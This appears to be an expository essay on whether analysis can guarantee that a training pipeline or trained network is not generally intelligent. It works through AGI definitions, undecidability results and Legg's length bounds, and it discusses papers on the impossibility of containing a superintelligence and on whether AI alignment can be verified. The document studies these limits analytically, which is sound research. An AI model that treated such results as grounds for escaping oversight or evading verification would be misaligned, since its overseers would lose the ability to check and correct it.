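# Can analysis show that an algorithm will not produce general intelligence?

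## What would have to be shown, and about what

General intelligence in a machine is the ability to perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers usually call a system with that ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they disagree about what qualifies. Most software, such as a payroll program, is nowhere near it. Machine learning systems are harder to judge, because engineers write a procedure that searches for a program instead of writing the program themselves, and they find out afterwards what the resulting program does. A non-generality guarantee would be a checkable demonstration that a given system, or whatever a given training procedure produces, is not generally intelligent.

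Suppose a freight company wants a neural network that reads customs declarations and flags errors. Its engineers have the training code, a few million old declarations and a rented cluster of chips. Before training starts, the board wants assurance that the result will not be generally intelligent. The board has reason to want this, because the engineers can judge a narrow system by its one job. In an essay on AGI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that users of a general system have reasons to use it in ever more environments, which makes valid tests and requirements hard to write. But the guarantee would not make the model safe. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could arrive before AGI does.

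### Why anyone expects an accident

During training, an objective scores the network's answers and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters to improve the score. After enough rounds, the parameters encode some method of doing the task. The engineers choose the objective, but they don't see the method until training has produced it. Suppose the task is to find errors in customs declarations, which cover every kind of traded good, contain sums that have to add up, and are sometimes filled in by importers who lie. Memorised rules would catch many errors, but a system with a working grasp of goods, prices and motives would catch more, and a strong enough optimisation algorithm might find such a system simply because it scores better.

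Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought worries of this kind to a wide readership. MIRI's essay makes a similar point about goals: a powerful search will probably hit on solutions that no growing child would think of. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced a scale called "Levels of AGI", observe that people who discuss AGI typically have in mind "emergent" capabilities as well, meaning ones the developer did not anticipate. (Theorists use the term learned optimisation for the special case in which the program that training finds is itself a searcher.)

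Human evolution is the standard analogy. Natural selection favored organisms that survived and reproduced, and it produced brains that can prove theorems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes the human mind as general far beyond the environments and tasks that guided its evolution. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concludes that it is possible to build human-like agents through evolution, because real-world evolution produced people.

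The analogy with evolution shows little more than that such a search can produce general intelligence. It rests on one success, and the only observers of that success are its products. If evolution had run on a thousand planets and produced nothing more intelligent than beetles on 999 of them, the thinkers on the last planet would see what people on Earth see. The record is therefore weak evidence of how often such a search produces general intelligence, and weaker still for a search that lasts three weeks and covers only customs forms.

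Evolution and training also differ in mechanism. Chollet notes that natural selection can pass very little information into the genome, so people are born with little ready-made knowledge and acquire most of their skills during their lives. Training changes a network's parameters directly, and these may have room for a great many separate narrow skills. Training could therefore put less pressure on the network to become a general learner, at least until there is more data than it can memorise.

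### Code, pipeline, network

Armstrong counts neural networks, evolved programs, and conventional code as algorithms. This breadth is sensible, but it means "the algorithm" in the freight company's case could be any of three objects, and an assurance about one does not carry over to the others.

The program text is the training code, perhaps a few thousand lines that define the network's layers and feed it data. An analyst learns little from reading it, because much the same code, with other data and a far longer run, could produce a general chatbot. The training pipeline is the code together with the architecture, the data, the objective and the computing budget. The board is asking about the pipeline, because the network does not exist yet. Random starting values and a random ordering of the data usually give a different network on each run, so a claim about the pipeline has to cover every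 network it could produce. The trained network is the file of numbers that results from training. It defines a function from inputs to outputs, which anyone with the file can run or take apart. By then the company has spent the money and, if its fear was justified, already has the system it feared.

A definition of intelligence can apply to the training algorithm but not to the trained network. Chollet calls the training algorithm the "intelligent system" and the frozen network it produces a "skill program", which is not itself intelligent. In these terms, the finished customs model could not be intelligent whatever it did. Language models are harder to classify this way, because they can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt while their parameters stay fixed. Chollet allows a skill program to keep a working memory and adapt within its task, but a frozen network that adapts across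 thousands of tasks looks more like his intelligent system than like its product.

### How strong an assurance

The most the board could ask for is a proof that covers all inputs. Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that this requires a formal mathematical argument from a description of the system and a description of the trait, with the trait stated precisely enough for a machine to interpret. MIRI's essay treats even formal proofs about AGI as only probabilistic evidence, though especially strong, because the assumptions behind them may be false. A proof about the network as described will not cover a deployed version with a web browser added.

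A statistical bound is a weaker, numerical claim. Suppose the engineers draw 3,000 tasks at random from a large, stated pool, and the finished model fails every one. If its true success rate on the pool were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls below 5% once *p* passes roughly 0.1%. The engineers can then report, with 95% confidence, that the model solves fewer than about one in a thousand tasks from that pool when they are posed as they were in the test. Bounding the pipeline in the same way would require many independent training runs, because each run gives only one sample of the models the pipeline can produce.

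Audited evidence is weaker still. An outsider checks that the company used the data and computation it declared and ran the tests as it described. The result is a reasoned judgement without an error rate, and it can be no stronger than the argument linking those records to the absence of general intelligence.

### Showing presence and showing absence

One win over a grandmaster shows that a chess program can play chess, even if it later loses. Inability is harder to establish. A system is general, in the sense used here, if for most tasks in some wide range there is *some* way of using it that gets the task done well. The way of using it includes the prompt and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated calls. Denying that a system is general therefore means claiming that, for a large share of the tasks, *every* way of using it fails. One success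 is enough to show that a system can do a task, but a failure rules out only one prompt, and there are too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 pieces each.

Morris and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view. They write that showing a system is not an AGI at a given level only requires identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. They are right about tasks. A few well-chosen failures can refute a claim of generality, while the evidence for such a claim only ever covers a sample of tasks. They concede that a system that passes most of a benchmark might still fail an untried test, but they set that possibility aside as practically irrelevant.

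It is hard to show that a system cannot do a task, because a test may not draw out its best performance. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the "Expert" level, but adds that in practice it may be only "Competent" because its prompting interface is too complex for most users to get the best out of it. A tester who prompted like those users would have underrated the system. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the elicitation used to test it.

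A guarantee also has to name the scaffolds it covers. If a scaffold may call another company's general model, even a very simple program would count as generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark should allow AI-powered tools. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards discounting such help, and use the term "capability contortion" for cases where a search engine or a very long prompt stands in for a memory the system lacks. That suits a study of the system's own abilities. The board has more reason to count any scaffold an employee could build, because it is concerned with what the model might do next month.

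This is why analysis attracts people who have given up on exhaustive testing. MIRI's essay quotes Hinchman and colleagues (2012), who wrote that testing every state and every range of input in autonomous military systems is becoming impossible, whereas analysis of the software can prove the absence of negative properties.

### Definitions an analyst could use

Proving that an algorithm will not produce general intelligence requires a definition of general intelligence. The mathematician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Fox adapts the idea to a lower bar, a machine that matches any human in many, if not all, intellectual activities. A guarantee that a model will not reach this lower bar is harder to obtain but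 more useful, because it also rules out ultraintelligence. If we proved only that the customs model will not be ultraintelligent, it could still be as able as its designers.

| Definition | What counts as general | What the analyst must still fix | Form it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, after Good | Parity with many or all human intellectual activities | The activities, and how many are "many" | Neither specification nor battery until someone lists the activities |
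| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills over a scope of tasks | The scope, task values, skill thresholds and a cut-off | Formal specification, but uncomputable; a test battery in practice |
| Morris and colleagues | A set level of human performance on most non-physical tasks | The level, the task list and the pass mark | Test battery, which they leave for others to build |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A match for a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains | The particular tests and the grading | Test battery that people grade |

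Chollet's is the only one of the four in mathematical form. He defines the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks as

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

θ is the skill level that counts as solving task *T*, and ω is the value the analyst places on reaching it. The sum covers the courses of training *C* that get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability *p*. *P* measures how much of the solution the system started with, and *E* measures how much relevant information it took in during training. *GD*, generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, taken together. A system scores well if it becomes skilled at highly novel tasks with little prior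 knowledge or experience. *P*, *E* and *GD* are all built from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a logician's commentary, finds the formalism unconvincing. Chollet proves no theorems with it. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, up to an additive constant that theorists normally ignore, and in a ratio the constant matters. Gurevich takes a task whose generalisation difficulty is 1/100, switches to a language in which every complexity is a million bits greater, and gets 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1. Fixing one language in advance would cure that. It would not cure his other complaint, that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity or even stays within a fixed distance of it. (Legg and Hutter's universal measure, another formal candidate,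 also draws on algorithmic information theory.)

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. He regards general intelligence as a spectrum, so a yes-or-no guarantee would need a cut-off that he does not supply. To measure it, he offers ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Mathematical notation alone does not remove the dependence on tests. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines an agent's score in each family of abilities as its worst result over a set of test batteries, and defines levels as thresholds on those scores, so what the scores and levels mean depends on the choice of batteries.

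If the board used the Levels of AGI, it would first have to pick a level. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, so a guarantee at that level must exclude anything as capable as a 2023 chatbot. It would be far easier to rule out "Competent AGI", which means reaching at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) would give the board finer choices. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the Levels of AGI treat generality as either "narrow" or "general", and they propose five degrees based on the breadth of tasks an agent masters. Morris and colleagues think nobody can list all the tasks open to a general intelligence, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. This is reasonable for measurement but awkward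 for proof, because the property to be ruled out could change after the proof was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more concrete definition. They take ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of test data, weight each at 10%, and define AGI as a score of 100%. In 2025 they scored GPT-5 at 57% and GPT-4 at 27%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not pass, because the standard requires parity across the whole profile.

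This makes a guarantee suspiciously easy to give the freight company. One of the ten domains is hearing, where a network that accepts only text would presumably score nothing, so it could never reach 100%. The engineers could prove this in one line without telling the board anything it wanted to know. The rule for combining scores matters just as much, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averaging rules. An ordinary average of GPT-5's ten domain scores is 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero.

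A claim about a test battery can be precise enough to prove. If a machine does the scoring, "No prompt of up to 1,000 word-pieces gets this network above 50% on these 600 puzzles" is a mathematical statement. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability. Where success really is necessary, a proven failure rules the ability out, but a success does not establish it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A network could therefore provably fail such a battery and still be good at many things it does not test.

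## Undecidability: no checker works for every program

Suppose the freight company's board picks one of these definitions. The most convenient assurance would then be a checker, software that takes any program and reports whether it is generally intelligent. The engineers could run it on the customs model this year and on its replacement next year. Under many definitions, no such checker can exist, however much computing power the company buys. This follows from mathematics that dates from the 1930s. The mathematics rules out only a method that works for every program, and leaves open what anyone can prove about a particular one.

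### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and input, which will happen. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Turing reasoned about simple devices, now called Turing machines, that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

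Suppose a halting checker H existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H is checking D itself, and D does the opposite of whatever H outputs. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

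Running a program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does. But a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day, so observing it provides no general way to confirm that it will never halt.

### A program that is general exactly if another one halts

To show that some new question is undecidable, computer scientists usually show that anyone who could answer it could also solve the halting problem. Take any Turing machine T, any input I, and a program G that everyone accepts as generally intelligent. Then write a program B that works as follows:

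1. Run T on I and throw away the result.
2. Read the user's input, run G on it, and output whatever G outputs.

If T halts on I, B gives the same outputs as G after a delay. If T never halts on I, B never reaches the second step and outputs nothing. So B is general exactly if T halts on I. We can build B by pasting program texts together, so we could use a perfect checker for general intelligence to decide whether T halts on I. No such checker can exist, because no program can decide this for every T and I.

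The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that some program is general, since otherwise a checker that always output "not general" would always be right. The second is that a program that never outputs anything is not general. The third is that general intelligence is a semantic property, meaning that it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so B still counts as general however long its output is delayed. The first two are hard to object to, but the third is open to dispute.

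This limit applies to more than intelligence. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every semantic property of programs is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. His theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The board wants to establish the absence of general intelligence, and there the result is worse. Imagine a less ambitious checker that eventually confirms "not general" for every program that isn't general, but may run forever on programs that are. Run it on B, and run T on I at the same time. One of the two must eventually finish, and whichever does so settles whether T halts. So this checker cannot exist either. The same goes for proofs. A computer can list all the proofs in a fixed formal system, so if the system proves only truths, there must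 be programs that are not general but that it cannot prove are not general. (Legg's incompleteness theorem is a relative of this result, for programs that predict sequences.)

### Would anyone know that superintelligence had arrived?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to advanced AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2016 preprint with a journal version in 2021. Their main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To prove it, they replace G in the construction with a routine that harms humans, so that the combined program does harm if and only if T halts. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine and would take the state of the world as input, and infer that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing such a machine.

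Alfonseca and colleagues give much less space to their claim about intelligence, which appears in both the preprint and the journal version, where it opens a section called "Deciding Intelligence". They write that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because deciding whether a machine exhibits intelligence is as hard as deciding whether it is containable. They base this on Rice's theorem, which they describe as showing that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable.

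That version leaves out the word "semantic", and without it the claim is false, as the example of counting lines shows. The omission matters because the dispute is over whether intelligence is semantic. Their conclusion about not knowing would not follow anyway, because people could learn that a particular machine was superintelligent by giving it hard problems and watching it solve them. Undecidability rules out a procedure that sorts all possible machines correctly, but nobody needs such a procedure to recognise one superintelligent machine.

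Alfonseca and colleagues grant that formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, works for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. They think it is useless against superintelligence, because programmers would write one in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, and would connect it to powerful sensors. The first reason is weak, since programmers also write payroll software in Turing-complete languages. The second is stronger, but a model that reads customs forms is closer to the train scheduler. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods remain possible for the containment problem, with an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero.

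### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The response accepts the mathematics but argues that the result concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers reason about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Verification researchers have proved that a whole operating system is correctly implemented. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

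CSER then considers the assumption that a superintelligent machine might run any program as a subroutine, in which case the analysis would again have to cover arbitrary programs. It answers that engineers could build an AI that does not do this. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would pick subroutines that are likely to finish and be useful. A system that ran arbitrary programs would hardly deserve to be called superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation step by step, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

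Some programming languages put this into practice. In the online forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, one contributor points to Idris and Coq, whose compilers accept a program only if they can establish that it halts. Another contributor, who helped write the Cambridge response, says the argument from Rice's theorem "proves too much", because it would mean nobody could show anything about any program.

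I find the reply decisive against the inference from "undecidable" to "hopeless".

But it offers the board less comfort than it seems to. The engineers in CSER's examples wrote their programs, often with a proof in mind, whereas nobody writes a trained network. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. It also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, but it is easy to write one that is unpredictable to everyone alive. For example, ten lines of code can search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors and stop when they find one, and no mathematician knows whether that program halts.

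### Does intelligence have a deadline?

Fox disputes the third assumption, that general intelligence is semantic. If OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question, Fox thinks the delay would have affected whether people called it intelligent, however good the answers were. Similarly, if T runs for a billion years before it halts, program B has the same outputs as G but is useless, so it is no longer true that B is general exactly if T halts.

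Fox turns this into a conjecture that, for some computable function *t*, every intelligent machine finishes within *t*(*n*) steps on every input of length *n*. If so, adding enough idle loops to an intelligent machine makes it exceed the limit. The slowed machine computes the same function but is no longer intelligent, so intelligence is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were mistaken to call intelligence undecidable, and that the question is open until someone supplies a more complete formal definition.

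As Fox points out, a property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. The paper includes another theorem that could prove such a property undecidable. It applies when some machines have the property along with every other machine that computes the same function, and only finitely many other machines have it. But this theorem can never apply if Fox's conjecture is true, because every machine has equivalents that are too slow to have the property. Settling whether the property is decidable therefore takes a different argument.

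Neither Fox nor Alfonseca and colleagues give the following one, which is an original derivation from standard parts. Call a program general if, at every input length from 100 characters up, it reaches a stated pass mark on tasks of that length within *t*(*n*) steps. Take T, I and G as before, and write a program C that does this with an input of length *n*:

1. Simulate T on I for *n* steps.
2. If T has not halted by then, run G on the input and output the result.
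3. If T has halted, output a blank page.

If T never halts, C always gives the same output as G, with only a short delay. If T halts after *k* steps, C outputs a blank page for every input of *k* characters or more. So C is general if and only if T never halts, and a perfect checker for timely general intelligence would again solve the halting problem.

This requires the definition to cover inputs of every length, since otherwise C could pass despite failing on very long inputs. The time limit must also allow for the simulation in addition to G's own running time. If G only just meets the limit, the construction would fail, but a slightly looser limit would fix it.

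If a machine can grade the tasks, Fox's deadline lets the board confirm every case of non-generality, which no procedure can do without the deadline. A computer can go through the input lengths in order, run the program on every input of each length for *t*(*n*) steps, and stop at the first length where the program misses the pass mark. This search eventually stops on every program that is not general in the sense just defined, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take, and on a general program it never ends.

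If the definition caps both the input length and the running time, the question becomes decidable. There are then finitely many inputs and every run ends, so a checker can try them all and grade the results, though this may take an absurd amount of computation. Capping the running time at a fixed number of steps is nearly enough by itself, because a program limited to a million steps cannot read past the first million characters. Capping only the input length is not enough, because program B can still run T forever before it reads anything.

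A cap on input length is reasonable for any definition based on human performance. A person reading 300 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would finish about 13 billion words. If T halts after a quadrillion steps, C matches G on everything a person could read, and it seems wrong to deny that C is general because of what it does with longer inputs. So under Fox's deadline, undecidability returns only for definitions that include tasks no human could attempt.

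Published work on running time supports both points. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, uses the same device, a machine that simulates another for about as many steps as its input is long and loops forever if the other halts. Gajser proves that no algorithm can determine, for every multi-tape Turing machine, whether it keeps to a given time limit if that limit is at least *n* + 1 steps at every input length *n*, which is roughly the time needed to read the whole input. If the limit is lower than that at even one length, an algorithm can check it.

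Machines with a single tape are easier to check. Gajser finds that an algorithm can check whether such a machine keeps to a suitable time limit that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*, but machines that keep to these limits can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. Even then, checking can take a long time. For non-deterministic one-tape machines with *q* states and a limit of *Cn* + *D* steps, *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013) shows that the checking time cannot grow more slowly than *q* to the power (*C* − 1)/4.

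Gajser's results are about speed alone. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, had already extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend on both a program's outputs and how fast its running time grows. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, generalise this result and give sorting as an example. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly in time proportional to *n* log *n*. "Performs as well as a skilled adult, in time proportional to *n*²" is a property of the same kind. The proof needs a model of computing in which one program can simulate all others without changing how their running times grow. Baldan and colleagues note that single-tape machines appear to allow this, while multi-tape machines seem not to.

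### Certify some programs and answer "unknown" for the rest

A sound checker for non-generality can output "unknown" for some programs, as long as it never outputs "not general" for a general one. Such checkers exist, since one that always outputs "unknown" is sound. The question is how many programs a useful checker could certify as not general.

The Idris and Coq compilers take this approach to halting. They reject some programs that would halt, and the programmer then rewrites the program in a form the compiler accepts. Undecidability therefore creates extra work for programmers, but users never get a false assurance that a program halts. A company could likewise deploy only what its checker certifies.

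A simple sound rule would certify a program as lacking general intelligence if it reads at most 60 bits of input and keeps no memory between runs, provided the definition of general intelligence requires tasks that take more than 60 bits to state. Restricting the output is less effective than it looks, because a customs program that can output only "flag" or "pass" could still convey an essay one bit at a time if it can read requests such as "Is the next bit of your essay a 1?" The freight company's model reads free text, so the 60-bit rule would return "unknown" for it.

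Every sound checker that always finishes must fail to certify some harmless programs. Let E be a payroll program that also contains a copy of the checker and the full text of G. When E starts, it runs the checker on its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way. If the checker outputs "not general", E behaves as G, and otherwise it does the payroll. An output of "not general" would therefore be false, so a sound checker has to output "unknown", and E only ever does the payroll.

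The same trick works with any other behaviour in place of payroll. Baldan and colleagues prove a general version, which implies that for every possible input-output behaviour, a sound checker leaves at least one program with that behaviour uncertified. This is less damaging than it sounds, because E's source code contains a complete general intelligence behind a switch, and a cautious board might want such a program marked "unknown". The theorem also leaves open how often a good checker would fail on programs that companies want to run.

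### A proof that truthful systems are not AGI

Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that program E will only ever do the payroll, even though the checker cannot certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar gap to prove a theorem in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem states that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

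The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once. If A output "well-behaved", it would be wrong, so a safe A never does, and the program stops. Humans who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program halts, but A can never output that conclusion, and this one unsolved instance is enough to disqualify it.

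Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to planning and to deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. In the reachability case, the network is finite, and the system fails if its running time is slightly shorter than the size of the network, even though a human has a short proof of the answer. They also relax the requirement of perfect truthfulness, so that the system only has to always finish and state halting probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, the system always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

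"Safe" in this paper means truthful, so a system that gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent would count as safe. But the conclusion, taken literally, is a non-generality guarantee. If the freight company could show that its model never makes a false claim, the theorem would imply that the model is not an AGI.

The certificate would be of little use. A system that cured every disease and ran every company would also fail to be an AGI in this sense if it was truthful and trusted, because it could not solve one puzzle about itself. A person would fail in the same way. If an infallible mathematician called Alice takes the place of A, and the program loops if she declares it well-behaved, then she cannot correctly declare it well-behaved, although her colleagues can. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst-case results and that a system could still solve a vast number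 of interesting problems. They also say readers may treat their definition as one of superintelligence, but it is too strict for that as well, since a machine could far surpass every human at almost everything and still not meet it.

### Finite hardware and self-modification

Real computers have finite memory, which seems to exempt them from all these theorems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to show that it does not. The paper, which is mostly about safety, first applies Rice's theorem to "alignment properties", meaning sets of safe behaviours, and then considers finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware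 configurations. This argument is a reply to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that restricting AI to machines that always halt makes alignment decidable.

The paper concedes that exhaustive search can settle whether any single, fixed finite system is safe, though the search may require more computation than is possible. The same reasoning applies to whether such a system is general, under a capped definition of generality. This is the case the board cares about, because the freight company has one model on one cluster and does not need a certificate that covers every finite machine anyone could build.

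Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. The paper models an update as a computable rule that turns one program into another, and proves that for certain rules no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the update will change its safety status. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem. One condition of the result is that an update's effect depends only on the function the old program computed. Ordinary retraining does not meet this condition, because it works on the network's parameters, and two networks with identical outputs can behave differently after the same training step.

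According to a corollary about generality, no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, and only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification. Gumbau Mezquita calls such systems narrow, and concludes that only narrow AI can be permanently certified as safe.

The corollary does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it produces an output for every input, and the update rule makes a program fail on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe after the update, so a one-line algorithm can predict the result by always answering "unsafe".

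The second half fails too. A counterexample keeps the same meaning of "safe" and uses an update rule in which the new program begins every run by running the old program on input 0. If the old program outputs 0 there, the new one loops forever. If it outputs any other number, the new one runs the old program on the actual input and adds 1 to the result. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If the first program outputs 1 whatever the input, its successors output 2, then 3, and so on. The behaviour keeps changing forever, yet a one-line induction proves that it always stays safe. The corollary rests on the inference that CSER objected to in 2021, from "no method works for every program" to "no proof exists for this one".

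Even a repaired corollary would not help show that a system lacks general intelligence, because "narrow" here only means that the system's behaviour no longer changes. A frozen model that could do every office job would therefore count as narrow. The definition would also exclude a spam filter whose behaviour changed every night. The freight company can treat each retrained version of its customs model as a new program and repeat its checks before using it.

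## Program length and computing power

A program's length is easy to check, and Rice's theorem does not apply because length is a property of the text. If general intelligence needed a long program, the freight company's board could use a sound one-line checker that certified every program below a certain size as not generally intelligent. The idea is plausible because a person who can mend an engine, argue about politics and read a customs form seems to hold a great deal of information, and ten lines of code hold very little. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a version of this idea, but his theorem rules out almost nothing that anyone would want a program to do.

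### Every predictor fails on some sequence

Legg's theorem, like Chollet's formula, uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because short programs are too few to produce more than a tiny fraction of the possible records. The theorem needs only an upper bound on complexity, so Gurevich's objection that no algorithm computes it does not affect the theorem. The length of any program that produces the output is an upper bound, so a predictor whose text is 5,000 bits long has a complexity of at most 5,000 bits.

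Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of bits and guess each bit before seeing it. A predictor has unlimited time and memory, but it must always give an answer. It learns a sequence if every guess is right from some point on. The sequences considered are all computable, meaning that some program prints them bit by bit forever. Legg writes *P*ₙ for the set of predictors that learn every computable sequence of complexity at most *n*. A member of *P*₁₀₀₀ would learn any sequence that a 1,000-bit program can generate. Legg argues that the limits on predictors also apply to agents, because an agent that chooses actions has to predict their rewards.

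Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random bits come first. But no predictor learns every sequence. For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what *p* guesses from the bits before it, so *p* is wrong every time. A program can print this sequence by running *p* and flipping each guess, and it need be only a few lines longer than *p*. So every predictor fails on a sequence whose complexity is greater than its own by at most a constant *c*, the length of those few lines.

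In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. The argument also holds if *p* guesses at random, because the program then writes whichever bit *p* is less likely to guess, and *p* does no better than chance.

If *p* belongs to *P*ₙ, it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so the sequence built to make it fail must have complexity greater than *n*. But that sequence has complexity at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the complexity of *p*. Therefore *K*(*p*) is greater than *n* − *c*, which gives the bound on length.

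Members of *P*ₙ exist, and Legg describes one of about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits. This predictor has to contain the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. No algorithm can compute that number for every *n*, because the predictor could then compute it from *n* instead of storing it, and would be far shorter than the bound allows.

### A guarantee for ten kilobytes

Suppose a contractor offers the freight company a self-contained program of 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, with no libraries, downloaded data or network parameters stored elsewhere. If the lines that flip its answers take 100 characters, or 800 bits, the program never learns some sequence of complexity at most 80,800 bits. If the board defines general intelligence as membership of *P*₁₀₀,₀₀₀, the program is provably not general. An analyst can prove this after checking the file size, without testing the program, and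 the proof holds however fast the computer is.

Sterkenburg warns that changing the programming language can change the complexity of a given sequence by any amount, so the analyst must choose the language first, as with Chollet's formula. If a language had a general intelligence as a built-in command, a one-word program could be general. Legg's theorem would still hold, because the sequence that the program fails to predict would also have a very short description in that language.

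More seriously, people would fail the board's definition too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptographic pseudorandom generators, short programs designed so that no reasonably fast algorithm can tell their output from coin flips without the secret key. With a fixed key built in, such a generator might be a few thousand bits long. No unaided person could learn to predict its output, or therefore belong even to *P*₁₀,₀₀₀.

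### The sequences that need a long predictor

Legg's own paper contains the result that makes the guarantee nearly useless. One predictor of fixed size learns every sequence that some program can print fast enough, where "fast enough" means that, from some point on, the program prints the first *n* bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor works as follows:

1. Run every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
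2. Keep the programs that printed the *n* observed bits and at least one more.
3. Put these in a fixed order, and guess the next bit that the first of them printed.

Once *n* is large enough, the predictor always keeps a program that generates the sequence. Every program ahead of it in the order eventually prints a wrong bit or exceeds the time limit. After all of them have failed, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

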